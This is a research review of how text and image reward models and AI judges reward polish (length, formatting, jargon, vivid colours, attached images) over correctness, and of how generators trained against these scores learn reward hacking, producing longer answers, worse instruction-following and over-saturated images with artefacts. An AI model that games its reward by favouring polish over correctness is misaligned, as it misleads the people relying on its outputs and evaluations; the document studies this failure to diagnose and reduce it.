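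The way the team built the data makes the result less surprising. After the filtering, the added pairs were the scorer's only evidence about that format, and the formatted answer won in all of them. The two answers in each pair differed in nothing else, so no other feature could explain the label. In ordinary data, formatted answers sometimes lose, and they differ from their rivals in many ways. The experiment shows that a few unambiguous pairs can create a bias, but not that a 1% imbalance in ordinary data would do the same.

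The win rates also don't measure how much a format adds to a score, so a scorer that prefers bold text in 88% of these pairs might still rank a plain correct answer above a bold wrong one.

Without filtering, a scorer trained on UltraFeedback chose the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. Filtering the format out of the data lowered these rates to 57.5% for bold text and 51.0% for lists. Zhang and colleagues conclude that filtering isn't enough to remove the bias, but their figures support a weaker claim, because with only 200 test pairs, 57.5% is barely distinguishable from chance.

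In a later experiment, the team deleted all pairs containing either format. This brought both win rates to within three points of 50%, but it also removed 57% of the pairs and lowered accuracy on the hard chat questions in RewardBench from 71.4% to 64.4%.

### Why labels can't separate a cause from its correlate

If careful writers give answers that are both correct and long, readers who care only about correctness will still end up choosing the longer ones. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, describe length as a confounder in this sense. They point out that a reward model can judge held-out pairs almost perfectly while relying on length, because length and quality are correlated in those pairs too. The mistake becomes visible only in pairs where the longer answer is not the better one.

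A theoretical account by Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, distinguishes two ways in which training can come to rely on an irrelevant feature. For each pair, let s be the chosen answer's polish minus the rejected answer's, and let q be the same difference in quality. Reliance on polish can arise if either of these conditions holds:

$$\mathbb{E}[s] \neq 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}[s\,q] \neq 0$$

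Under the first condition, polish predicts the winner directly. Under the second, polish correlates with quality and so gains some of quality's predictive value. Both conditions are properties of the source of the pairs, so collecting more pairs from the same source changes neither. The proof assumes that scores are a weighted sum of fixed features, which only approximates a neural network. It also concerns direct preference optimisation, which trains the generator on pairs without a separate scorer but uses the same logistic loss.

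Experiments with robots fit this account. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), standard methods improved only slightly as the number of comparisons grew from 200 to 2,000, and then levelled off. According to the paper, this happened because the extra comparisons reinforced the same misleading cues.

Balancing the data by length deals with the first condition but not necessarily the second. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, so the scorer had learned little else that was useful. On Stack, the correlation also disappeared, and accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, still well above chance.

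On RLCD, the correlation fell only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.62, possibly because the scorer was rewarding something that tends to come with length, such as detail. If so, part of the remaining correlation may be justified.

Testing whether people want a feature for its own sake requires changing only that feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for scorers trained on a widely used preference dataset from Skywork. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list or similar structure, it won 65.5%.

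The team then had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature, and rewrite them again to remove it, so that both versions had been through the same process. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The scorers' choices differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs for jargon, but in only about 15% for structure, because people also liked the structured versions.

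The scorers therefore seem to have rewarded jargon as if it made answers better, when it only tends to appear in better answers. Readers do seem to want structure. The rewritten answers may exaggerate the problem with jargon, though, because their jargon can be much heavier than that in most ordinary answers. One example changes "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" to a phrase about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

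The paper's headline figures are averages over five features. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a scorer. These figures don't show the difference between jargon and structure, so they are a poor guide to any single feature.

It makes sense for the scorer to rely on such cues because, as *Patterning in Practice* points out, they do predict the chosen answer in its training data. That paper proposes reweighting the data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) argues for collecting pairs that deliberately vary the relevant factors, rather than using whatever pairs users and chatbots happen to produce.

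### Which steps carry over to images

The part of the argument about labels applies to images without any change, since most human-preference scorers learn from the same kind of pairs. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* makes the confounding of beauty with the match to the prompt explicit by splitting the score of image x for prompt c into two parts:

$$r(x,c) = b(x) + m(x,c)$$

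Here b(x) is the image's average score over all prompts, and m(x,c) is the part that depends on the prompt. For an ordinary pair, the difference in scores is

$$r(x_w,c) - r(x_l,c) = \bigl[b(x_w) - b(x_l)\bigr] + \bigl[m(x_w,c) - m(x_l,c)\bigr]$$

where the subscripts w and l mark the winner and the loser. Training can reduce the loss by increasing either bracket. The first isn't purely a matter of beauty, since a hand with six fingers could lower an image's score for almost any prompt. If a pair instead consists of one image with a right and a wrong caption, b(x) cancels out and only the match to the prompt can reduce the loss.

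The team used this fact in a controlled experiment, training two scorers from the same small base model, Qwen3-2B, with the same settings. One learned only from ImageReward's human preference pairs, while the other also learned from about 37,000 pairs that each matched one image with a right and a wrong caption.

| Model | Agreement with human preferences | Visual understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, before preference training | 55.3% | 85.4% |
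| Trained on human preferences only | 66.3% | 78.4% |
| Trained on human preferences and caption pairs | 66.3% | 85.3% |

In the visual tests, which covered counting, position and the attributes of objects, a scorer had to choose which of two captions fitted an image. Preference training alone lowered scores on these tests by seven points. Other image scorers also do worse than their base models. The two trained scorers agreed equally often with human choices on held-out pairs, although one was much better at recognising what an image showed, so accuracy on held-out preferences didn't reveal the problem, as with length in text.

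The scorer trained with caption pairs also did better on pairs of generated images that people had labelled for their match to the prompt, choosing correctly 68.0% of the time, compared with 62.4% for the other scorer. A second base model, SmolVLM2, showed the same pattern on the visual tests. Its score fell from 76.1% to 69.4% after ordinary preference training, and the caption pairs brought it back to 73.6%.

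This experiment supports one half of the log-odds example, because ordinary preference training made the scorer worse at recognising correctness. It provides little evidence about the weight on beauty. The visual tests used the same image for both captions, so beauty couldn't affect the result. The team also never varied how often the more attractive image won, whereas Zhang and colleagues varied this for lists and bold text.

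Differences between image datasets are weaker evidence about that weight. In the log-odds example, the LAION aesthetic predictor's 76.8% accuracy on the HPSv2 test set would give a weight of ln(0.768/0.232), or 1.20, about three times the weight for length. On PickScore's test set, where the predictor does no better than chance, the weight would be close to zero. The preference for polish before training is therefore large in some image data and almost absent in other data.

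*Follow-Your-Preference++* found a similar contrast by having GPT-4 rate 1,000 pairs from each scorer's training data. In HPSv2's data, the winning images outscored the losing ones by 4.1 points for colour, 3.6 for composition and 1.4 for brightness. In PickScore's data, none of the differences exceeded 0.25 points. HPSv2 favours bright, detailed and vivid images, as one would expect from its data.

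The paper reports that PickScore does the opposite and favours dim lighting and muted colours. This is hard to explain from its training data, because winning and losing images there don't differ in colour, so the scorer should be neutral. The comparison is observational, and the two datasets also differ in their raters, prompts and image generators.

Filtering for agreement among raters can enlarge a preference for polish before training starts. Suppose each of five raters independently has a 60% chance of choosing the more polished image. All five choose the polished image in 7.8% of pairs and the plainer one in 1.0%. If developers keep only the unanimous pairs, the polished image is the preferred one in 88% of them.

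HPSv3's filter for annotator confidence may have had this effect. But real raters don't disagree at random. They may all agree because one image is plainly wrong, and then the filter would strengthen the signal for correctness too.

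## Whether the scorer misses the error or outweighs it

When a scorer ranks a polished wrong answer above a plain correct one, it may either have missed the error and ranked the answers on polish, or have detected the error but penalised it less than it rewarded polish.

A simplified formula makes the difference clearer. Let d be how strongly the scorer registers the error and p the wrong answer's lead in polish, with weights w_c for correctness and w_p for polish. The correct answer then leads by

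$$\Delta r = w_c\,d - w_p\,p$$

If the scorer misses the error, d is zero. If the scorer detects the error but polish outweighs it, d is positive, but the correctness term w_c d is smaller than the polish term w_p p.

### How an experiment tells them apart

Researchers can give the scorer a matched pair, in which the two outputs are equally polished and only one has the error. Polish then cancels out, and the correct output leads by w_c d. If the scorer ranks the matched pair correctly but the conflict pair wrongly, it penalises the error but gives polish more weight. If it does no better than chance on matched pairs, the error isn't affecting its score.

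A matched pair can't show whether this is because d is zero or because w_c is. That requires a separate measure of d, which researchers can get by asking the model directly about the error or by training a small classifier to detect signs of it in the network's internal state.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, apply a similar distinction to text. They call it a judgement error when a model misjudges an answer's quality, for example by preferring an answer that gives the square root of 36 as 7. They call it judgement bias when an irrelevant feature, such as a citation or an assertive tone, changes the model's choice. To separate the two, they measure bias only on pairs that the model ranked correctly before they added the feature.

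That rule can still count a preference as bias when the scorer barely detects the error. In RM-Bench's Schrödinger's cat example, the scorer ranked the matched pair correctly by only 0.01 points, so its preference for the longer wrong answer would count as bias. The difference between missing an error and outweighing it is therefore one of degree.

### What RM-Bench implies

RM-Bench has matched pairs in its Normal group and conflict pairs in its Hard group. But lower accuracy on Hard than on Normal doesn't prove that style outweighed errors the scorer had detected, because style can also decide pairs in which the scorer missed the error.

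Comparing the Hard group with the Easy group, where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, gives a rough estimate of how often style outweighs an error the scorer has detected. Suppose a scorer that misses an error is equally likely to favour either answer when the styles match. If style decided only the pairs where the scorer missed the error, it would raise accuracy in the Easy group as much as it lowered it in the Hard group. Any additional loss in the Hard group would come from errors that the scorer detected but gave less weight than style.

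| Scorer | Gain from Normal to Easy | Loss from Normal to Hard | Additional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 14.3 | 28.1 | 13.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (2024) | 12.1 | 26.0 | 13.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 6.2 | 15.6 | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 | 8.5 | 6.5 |

On this estimate, missed errors account for about half of the 2024 scorers' loss and outweighed errors for the other half. The newer scorers miss fewer errors, so their loss is smaller and outweighed errors make up a larger share of it. The split is approximate because a scorer may also misinterpret an answer's content and consistently score the wrong answer higher.

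### Why the remedies differ

If a scorer detects an error but gives polish more weight, developers can reduce the weight on polish or increase the penalty for mistakes. Neither change helps if the scorer misses the error. Removing every effect of style from the 2024 Skywork scorer would raise its Hard accuracy from 46.6% to about its Normal accuracy of 74.7%. It would still get about a quarter of the pairs wrong, and improving on those would require it to detect errors better.

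Sometimes the scorer can't detect the error because the evidence isn't in the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tests how giving a judge (a general language model prompted to assess answers) the source document affects which defects it catches. The paper sorts 49 categories of defect by how much of the evidence lies outside the answer. With the document, the judge's recall (the share of defects it caught) rose by an average of 0.21 for defects whose evidence lay entirely outside the answer, but fell by 0.10 for those whose evidence lay entirely within it.

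More evidence is less useful when the judge already has enough information to grade correctly. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a reference solution and a marking scheme and had them grade 224 exam answers by high-school students. Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points in 28.7% of cases. A second human grader, who re-marked 50 of the answers, never differed by that much.

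The team examined 64 of Gemini's large disagreements with the human graders. In 26 of them the dispute was over how serious a mistake was, and Gemini often gave partial credit where the graders had deducted the marks. In some cases it named the student's key mistake and still gave too high a mark. Such a judge needs stricter rules for deducting marks more than it needs help finding mistakes. Nothing in the study suggests that the students' answers were especially polished, so a judge can underweight an error even when there is little polish to outweigh it.

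The same judge was off by two or more points on only 12.8% of solutions written by language models. Benchmarks built from such answers, including RM-Bench, may therefore overstate how well judges detect the mistakes people make.

### Spatial errors in images

For images, the clearest test with matched pairs concerns the positions of objects. *Enhancing Spatial Understanding in Image Generation via Reward Modeling* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write prompts describing how several objects were arranged, and then to change one to three of the positions. One prompt puts a frying pan on the left burner of a stove and a kettle on the right, and the altered prompt swaps them.

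The same generator made an image from each version to limit differences in beauty. People then checked the pairs and kept 365 for the test. Each model had to choose the image that fitted the original prompt, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table also includes several vision-language models, which are language models that accept images.

| Model | One position changed | Two or three changed | All pairs |
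|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 43.3% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| ImageReward | 43.9% | 51.3% | 47.9% |
| PickScore | 46.1% | 55.1% | 50.9% |
| HPSv3 | 60.6% | 69.7% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.2% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 71.1% | 81.6% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.3% | 96.8% | 95.1% |
| SpatialScore | 93.9% | 97.8% | 95.8% |

With 365 pairs, random guessing would usually give an accuracy between 45% and 55%, and the three older human-preference scorers all fall within that range. They missed these errors, in that a misplaced object had no reliable effect on the scores they gave. A preference for beauty isn't needed to explain their mistakes, because the test never deliberately made the wrong image prettier.

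Two images from the same generator can differ in beauty by chance, and Tang and colleagues didn't measure this difference in their pairs. Such differences could mask a weak penalty for misplaced objects. The results therefore don't show whether the scorer fails to register position or gives it very little weight.

HPSv3 did better than the older scorers but still scored the wrong image higher in about a third of pairs. It also seems to let beauty outweigh errors, since it often scored the attractive image above a deliberately ugly one that BLIP and CLIP correctly scored as the better match to the prompt. Reducing its preference for beauty might fix some of those rankings, but wouldn't help it detect errors it misses, such as a misplaced kettle.

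### The information may be there but unused

A scorer can miss an error that its base model represents. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) examines a related weakness, CLIP's trouble matching attributes to objects. The captions "a red cube beside a blue ball" and "a blue cube beside a red ball" contain the same words, so a model that ignores which colour goes with which object can't tell them apart.

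The researchers trained simple linear classifiers on CLIP's image vectors and on its text vectors. Both kinds of vector contained enough information to tell which attribute belonged to which object, but comparing an image vector with a text vector lost this information. A scorer that relies on this comparison, as PickScore and HPSv2 do, could therefore miss an error even when its image vector contains the information needed to detect it.

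This may help explain the spatial results, although the study tested attributes and not positions. It can't be the whole explanation, because ImageReward combines text and image through cross-attention and did no better.

Tang and colleagues built SpatialScore by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 80,000 pairs with spatial errors, using a Bradley–Terry loss. It scored 95.8%, compared with 60.2% for the original model. A 3-billion-parameter version scored 89.1%, well above the untuned 72-billion-parameter model, so suitable training examples mattered more than size.

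The comparison somewhat favours SpatialScore, whose training pairs came from the same three generators and procedure as the test pairs. It was also instructed to assess positions, while PickScore and the HPS models predict overall preference. Still, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did well without this training, so the errors were visible in the images.

Prompted judges also don't seem to share a preference for attractive people when they assess how well an image matches its prompt. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied a beauty filter to pictures of people, and the average scores from eight judges changed by between −8.3% and +3.8%.

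### Judges that recognise the image but trust the answer

Text and image scorers differ in their base models, data and raters, so similar mistakes may not have the same cause. Models that handle both media allow a closer comparison. Most studies of these models use written answers to questions about an image, where any polish is in the writing but checking the answer requires looking at the picture.

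In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) changed a visual detail in correct answers, such as a colour or a number of objects, while keeping the writing fluent and the reasoning intact. When a judge ranked the altered answer at least as high as the correct one, they asked it a direct question about the image. They attributed the mistake to poor perception if the judge couldn't answer the question, and to reliance on the answer's description instead of the image if it could.

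| Judge | Correct rankings | Wrong, and failed the direct question | Wrong, but passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge after the team's training | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The two untrained judges answered the direct question correctly in more than half of the pairs they ranked wrongly. This is some evidence that they detected the errors but gave other qualities more weight. However, a judge that can recognise a detail when asked about it may not have checked that detail while ranking the answers, and some of the replies may have been correct by chance.

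The team trained on about 3,000 examples, each with a correct answer, a version with a visual error and a version with errors in both the visual details and the reasoning. The judge's failures to use visual evidence it could recognise fell by almost half, while its failures to recognise that evidence fell by a little under a third. The examples seem to have helped more with using visual evidence than with recognising it.

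Some other judges also make little use of the image. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) had 26 models rate answers from 1 to 10, first with the original image and then with a black one. It divided the drop in score by the largest possible drop, so a fall from 9 to 5 gives 4/8, or 0.5. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.912, Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning 0.680, and GPT-5.1 only 0.192.

GPT-5.1 penalised answers that didn't fit the question much more than answers that didn't fit the image. When the team replaced the question with an unrelated one, the model lowered its scores by the full amount, but an unrelated image gave a result of only 0.296. Poor visual perception is an unlikely explanation because GPT-5 scored 89% on the spatial test, though GPT-5 is an earlier model and the task was different.

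### Reward models that learn to ignore the picture

A reward model can learn from its training data to ignore images. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three datasets of written answers to questions about images. They built each one as they would a standard text reward model, but started from a vision-language model.

On test pairs from the same dataset as the training pairs, the text alone was usually enough to predict which answer had won. Removing the images only at test time lowered accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, and removing them from training too lowered it by just 1.2 points.

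The clues in the text didn't carry over well to other datasets. When the team tested the ordinary reward models on datasets the models hadn't been trained on, average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. On these new datasets, the ordinary models, which could use the image, were on average 39.5 points less accurate on pairs that a text-only model ranked incorrectly than on pairs it ranked correctly. Some of the pairs it got wrong may be harder, but the size of the gap suggests that models trained with images still relied heavily on the text.

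Length was only part of the problem. In the POVID dataset, the preferred answer was the longer one in just 31.5% of pairs, yet a text-only model reached 99.5% accuracy. The rejected answers were good answers with false details added, and these details were often irrelevant to the question. A model could learn to reject irrelevant details without checking whether they were true.

Text scorers learn to rely on length in a similar way, but the clue can be something other than polish. In POVID, the clue seems to have been unnecessary detail in the rejected answers, so a scorer could learn to penalise detail that other scorers reward.

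### Adding style to the same answers

*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges by changing only the wording of 96 answers about images. It softened some statements, for example from "there is" to "there appears to be", and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image".

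| Judge | Average score before | Average score after | Flagged for false visual content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 | 56.3% → 53.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 62.5% → 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 | 63.5% → 60.4% |

All three score increases were small but statistically significant. The number of flagged answers fell by only one for Claude Opus 5 and by three for each of the others. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from extra credit for the same answers, including flawed ones, rather than from missed errors.

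Fein and colleagues found that hedging had the opposite effect on text scorers, which penalised answers that began "I'm not entirely sure". But the two kinds of hedge differ. Saying there appears to be a bottle is a weaker claim than saying there is one, so a judge could reasonably be more lenient if there is no bottle. The opening phrase Liang and colleagues used may also make the answer seem based on the image. They report the combined effect of both changes, so their figures don't separate the contribution of each.

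### Answers that contain images

Judges can also favour an answer because it includes pictures. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,000 pairs covering image generation, image editing, mixed text and images, and visual reasoning. Some of the reasoning answers include sketches or other images made while solving the problem.

In reasoning pairs where only one answer contained images, GPT-5 chose correctly 88.2% of the time when that answer was better, but only 38.9% of the time when it was worse. The table shows accuracy for pairs with one right and one wrong final answer.

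| Judge | Both text only | Both with images | Only the right answer has images | Only the wrong answer has images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.0% | 48.1% | 39.0% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.6% | 50.4% | 81.5% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5 | 80.3% | 67.0% | 88.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6% | 66.2% | 79.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 84.8% | 87.0% | 72.0% |

The first two columns correspond to RM-Bench's Normal group, and the last corresponds to its Hard group. GPT-4.1 was barely better than chance when both answers had the same format, so it missed most of the errors and its choice depended largely on the images. GPT-5 detected many more errors, but its accuracy fell to 40% when only the wrong answer had images, which suggests that the images outweighed some of the errors it could detect.

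These columns use different problems and answers, so the comparison is less controlled than in RM-Bench. An image can also add more than polish, because a sketch can make the reasoning easier to check, though it can't make a wrong final answer right.

Hu and colleagues report that every judge strongly favoured answers with images, but in their own figures Qwen2.5-VL-7B did about equally badly whichever answer had the images. The 17.9-point gap they give for Gemini 3 Pro matches the pairs with faulty reasoning, while the gap for pairs with a wrong final answer is 15 points.

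### No shared test of text and image scorers

No published study seems to have run the same test of polish against correctness on both text and image scorers. Hu and colleagues note that most evaluations of reward models cover either text or image generation. Their benchmark comes close because it includes UnifiedReward, a scorer trained on human preferences in both media. Its choices matched people's on 59.8% of image-generation pairs and 55.1% of reasoning pairs with text-only answers. But the benchmark doesn't vary polish while holding correctness fixed, so we can't tell from these figures whether the same bias operates in both media.

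A direct test would be to train scorers from one base model on text preferences, image preferences or both, then give each scorer matched pairs and conflict pairs in each medium and ask it directly about the errors. If training on polished text also made a scorer favour polished images, that would be evidence of a shared mechanism within the model. If each bias appeared only after training in its own medium, text and image scorers could still behave alike because their labels are similar.

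## What happens when a generator is trained on the score

The tests described so far give a scorer finished outputs and record which one it scores higher. In training, the generator keeps changing in response to the score, so even a small preference for polish can have a large effect on its outputs.

### How a score changes probabilities

Training usually aims for a high average score while keeping the generator close to its starting point. Let π_ref be the generator before training, π the generator after it, and r(x, y) the score of output y for prompt x. The objective for each prompt is

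$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones and is zero if they are the same. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the old ones.

The generator that maximises this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

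Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best generator, take logarithms, solve for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π*. If training fully succeeded, it would therefore multiply each output's original probability by exp(r/β) and then rescale the results so they sum to 1.

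Suppose a polished wrong answer scores 0.2 above a plain correct one, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the correct one by e², or about 7.4. If the generator originally gave the correct answer 80% of the time and the wrong one 20%, it would now give the wrong one about 65% of the time.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.2 means that only 55% of people would prefer the wrong answer. Training raises those odds to the power 1/β, in this case the tenth power, which gives the factor of 7.4. Halving β would square that factor, to about 55.

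The same multiplication also favours correct answers when the scorer rewards correctness. An answer that is both correct and polished might outscore the other two, in which case training would favour it most. But multiplying can't raise a probability of zero, so this only helps if the generator already produces such answers occasionally. Whether training lowers accuracy therefore depends on the generator as well as the scorer.

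Real training only approximates this optimum. Two recent text experiments used a β of 0.001, so a lead of 0.2 would in theory multiply the odds by e²⁰⁰. The runs ended after 400 and 1,000 steps, long before the odds had changed that much, so their length probably limited the generator more than the penalty did.

### Length growth in text

Researchers first noticed the effect in the length of chatbot answers. According to *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. Some later benchmarks therefore correct for length. For AlpacaEval, which compares chatbot answers, the correction raised agreement with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

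Answer length can still grow sharply with a much better scorer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 language models with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest scorers on RM-Bench. The table shows scores and average answer lengths on two chat benchmarks. Only the AlpacaEval score corrects for length.

| Model | Arena-Hard-Auto | Tokens | AlpacaEval | Tokens |
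|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |

Answers at least doubled in length on both benchmarks. The smaller model gained 19 points on Arena-Hard-Auto but lost 6 on AlpacaEval, so much of its apparent improvement probably came from length. The larger model improved on both. The extra length doesn't seem to have been necessary, since a version of the training that discounted long answers did at least as well while lengthening answers far less.

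Fein and colleagues had found only a weak link between score and length among answers to the same chat prompt, for this scorer and four others. The doubling shows that a test on fixed answers can be a poor predictor of the result of training. But neither benchmark measures whether the longer answers contain more errors.

### When following instructions gets worse

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, come closer to measuring correctness. They trained models on 13,000 open-ended prompts using the same Skywork scorer, then tested the models on IFBench, where a program can check whether they followed the instructions, and on creative writing, which GPT-4.1 judged.

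For comparison, they also trained Qwen3-4B with scores from a prompted language model, which marked each answer against a list of criteria in one run and gave an overall score in the other. The token counts in the table are averages over three benchmarks and include the model's reasoning before its answer.

| Reward used to train Qwen3-4B | IFBench | Creative writing | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 16.5 | 3,792 |
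| Skywork scorer | 26.9 | 48.2 | 4,207 |
| Judge with a list of criteria | 33.1 | 28.9 | 4,125 |
| Judge giving an overall score | 32.9 | 23.5 | 4,248 |

Training on the Skywork scorer nearly tripled the model's creative writing score but made it worse at following checkable instructions. The effect was larger for GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model whose creative writing score rose from 47.5 to 80.6 while its IFBench score fell from 53.0 to 40.1. This is fairly direct evidence that training on a reward model can make outputs less correct.

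Length can't be the main reason, because training with the judge that gave an overall score led to the longest responses and still improved the IFBench score. The choice of scorer mattered more, as Weng and colleagues suggest. It isn't clear which qualities the Skywork scorer rewarded over following the instructions. GPT-4.1 may also favour polish, so the gain in creative writing could be partly superficial. The Qwen3-4B result is an average of three training runs with similar results, but the team trained GLM-4.7-Flash only once.

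Responses grew by only about 10% here, whereas Li and colleagues found that they doubled. One reason may be that Li and colleagues switched off the models' separate reasoning, while Weng and colleagues counted it towards response length, which could hide larger growth in the visible answers. Growth also varied by task, from 5% on hard chat prompts to 32% on creative writing.

### Length changes without a taste for length

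Length can change even if the reward only checks whether the final answer is right. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way, its solutions to MATH500, a set of maths problems, grew from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens with no change in accuracy. Its solutions to the harder AIME 2024 competition became shorter and more accurate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also reports that median lengths fell for two language models trained with checkable rewards.

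*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes such changes in answer length partly to the training data and partly to the algorithm's loss function. In its experiments, one model's answers became longer when training used both a maths dataset and another called ViRL39k, but much shorter when it used ViRL39k alone.

The paper gives GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, as an example of a method whose loss favours certain lengths. Li and colleagues used GRPO for their chat models, so the Skywork scorer may not have caused all of the doubling. Their length-discounted version shows that changing the reward can prevent most of the growth, but it doesn't show how much of the growth the scorer caused.

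### Training an image generator on different scorers

The most detailed comparison for images comes from Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, an open model that generates images, for about 3,000 steps with each of several rewards. These included HPS and Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. Another reward, ORM, was a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. They also combined HPS with the object detector.

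Training on HPS raised the scores from HPS and the LAION aesthetic predictor but lowered those from the object detector and the ORM. Backgrounds became vivid and colours over-saturated, while objects lost detail and moved out of their requested positions. The plot covers only the first 1,200 steps because the measurements began to collapse soon afterwards.

PickScore, which is also meant to predict human preferences, didn't rise consistently under any of the rewards. The higher HPS scores may therefore reflect features that HPS in particular rewards, more than an improvement that people in general would notice.

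Training on the object detector or ORM instead produced images that matched their prompts better by those two measures, but the scenes were simpler, with objects in the centre, and their HPS and aesthetic scores fell. Combining HPS with the object detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, though the colours still looked unnatural.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off. After 400 steps of training a generator on CLIP's score alone, that score had risen by 7.3% and the HPS score had fallen by 2.8%. Optimising a measure of either prompt matching or preference can make images worse on the other.

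They blame such failures partly on setting the same target score for every prompt, when some prompts allow much higher scores than others. But the target is a constant in the loss they give, so it doesn't affect the gradient. The more convincing part of their argument is that training keeps pushing the score up even when an image is already about as good as its prompt allows.

### Artefacts that the scorers miss

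Every reward that Hong and colleagues tried also produced structural artefacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, they collected 202 pairs of images. The two images in each pair shared a prompt, and people had judged that only one contained artefacts. Accuracy in the table counts a tie as half a correct choice.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
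|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS did no better than chance. The aesthetic predictor did slightly worse, so it may reward something that tends to accompany artefacts, perhaps stronger colours or more detail. Training a generator on either score does little to discourage artefacts.

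The object detector and ORM rarely preferred the flawed image, but about 70% of the time they failed to detect the error and gave both images the same score. A detector can recognise a chair whether or not one leg is missing.

ImageReward was well above chance, which fits the fact that its raters were told to consider fidelity. Hong and colleagues are right that no existing scorer penalised artefacts reliably, but the scorers differ enough to matter.

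One pair of images shows how several scorers can fail together. On a prompt for a handbag to the left of a toaster, HPS gave the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. ORM also scored the flawed image higher, at 1.0 to 0.60, and the object detector gave both 0.9, so the sum of the three rewards would still have been higher for the flawed image.

### Adding a penalty for artefacts

ArtifactReward, in the last row of the table, is the team's own remedy. Its score is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. An automated procedure improved the wording of the question using about 200 example images. The final version includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements, which matters because penalising anything unusual would add to the bias towards conventional images.

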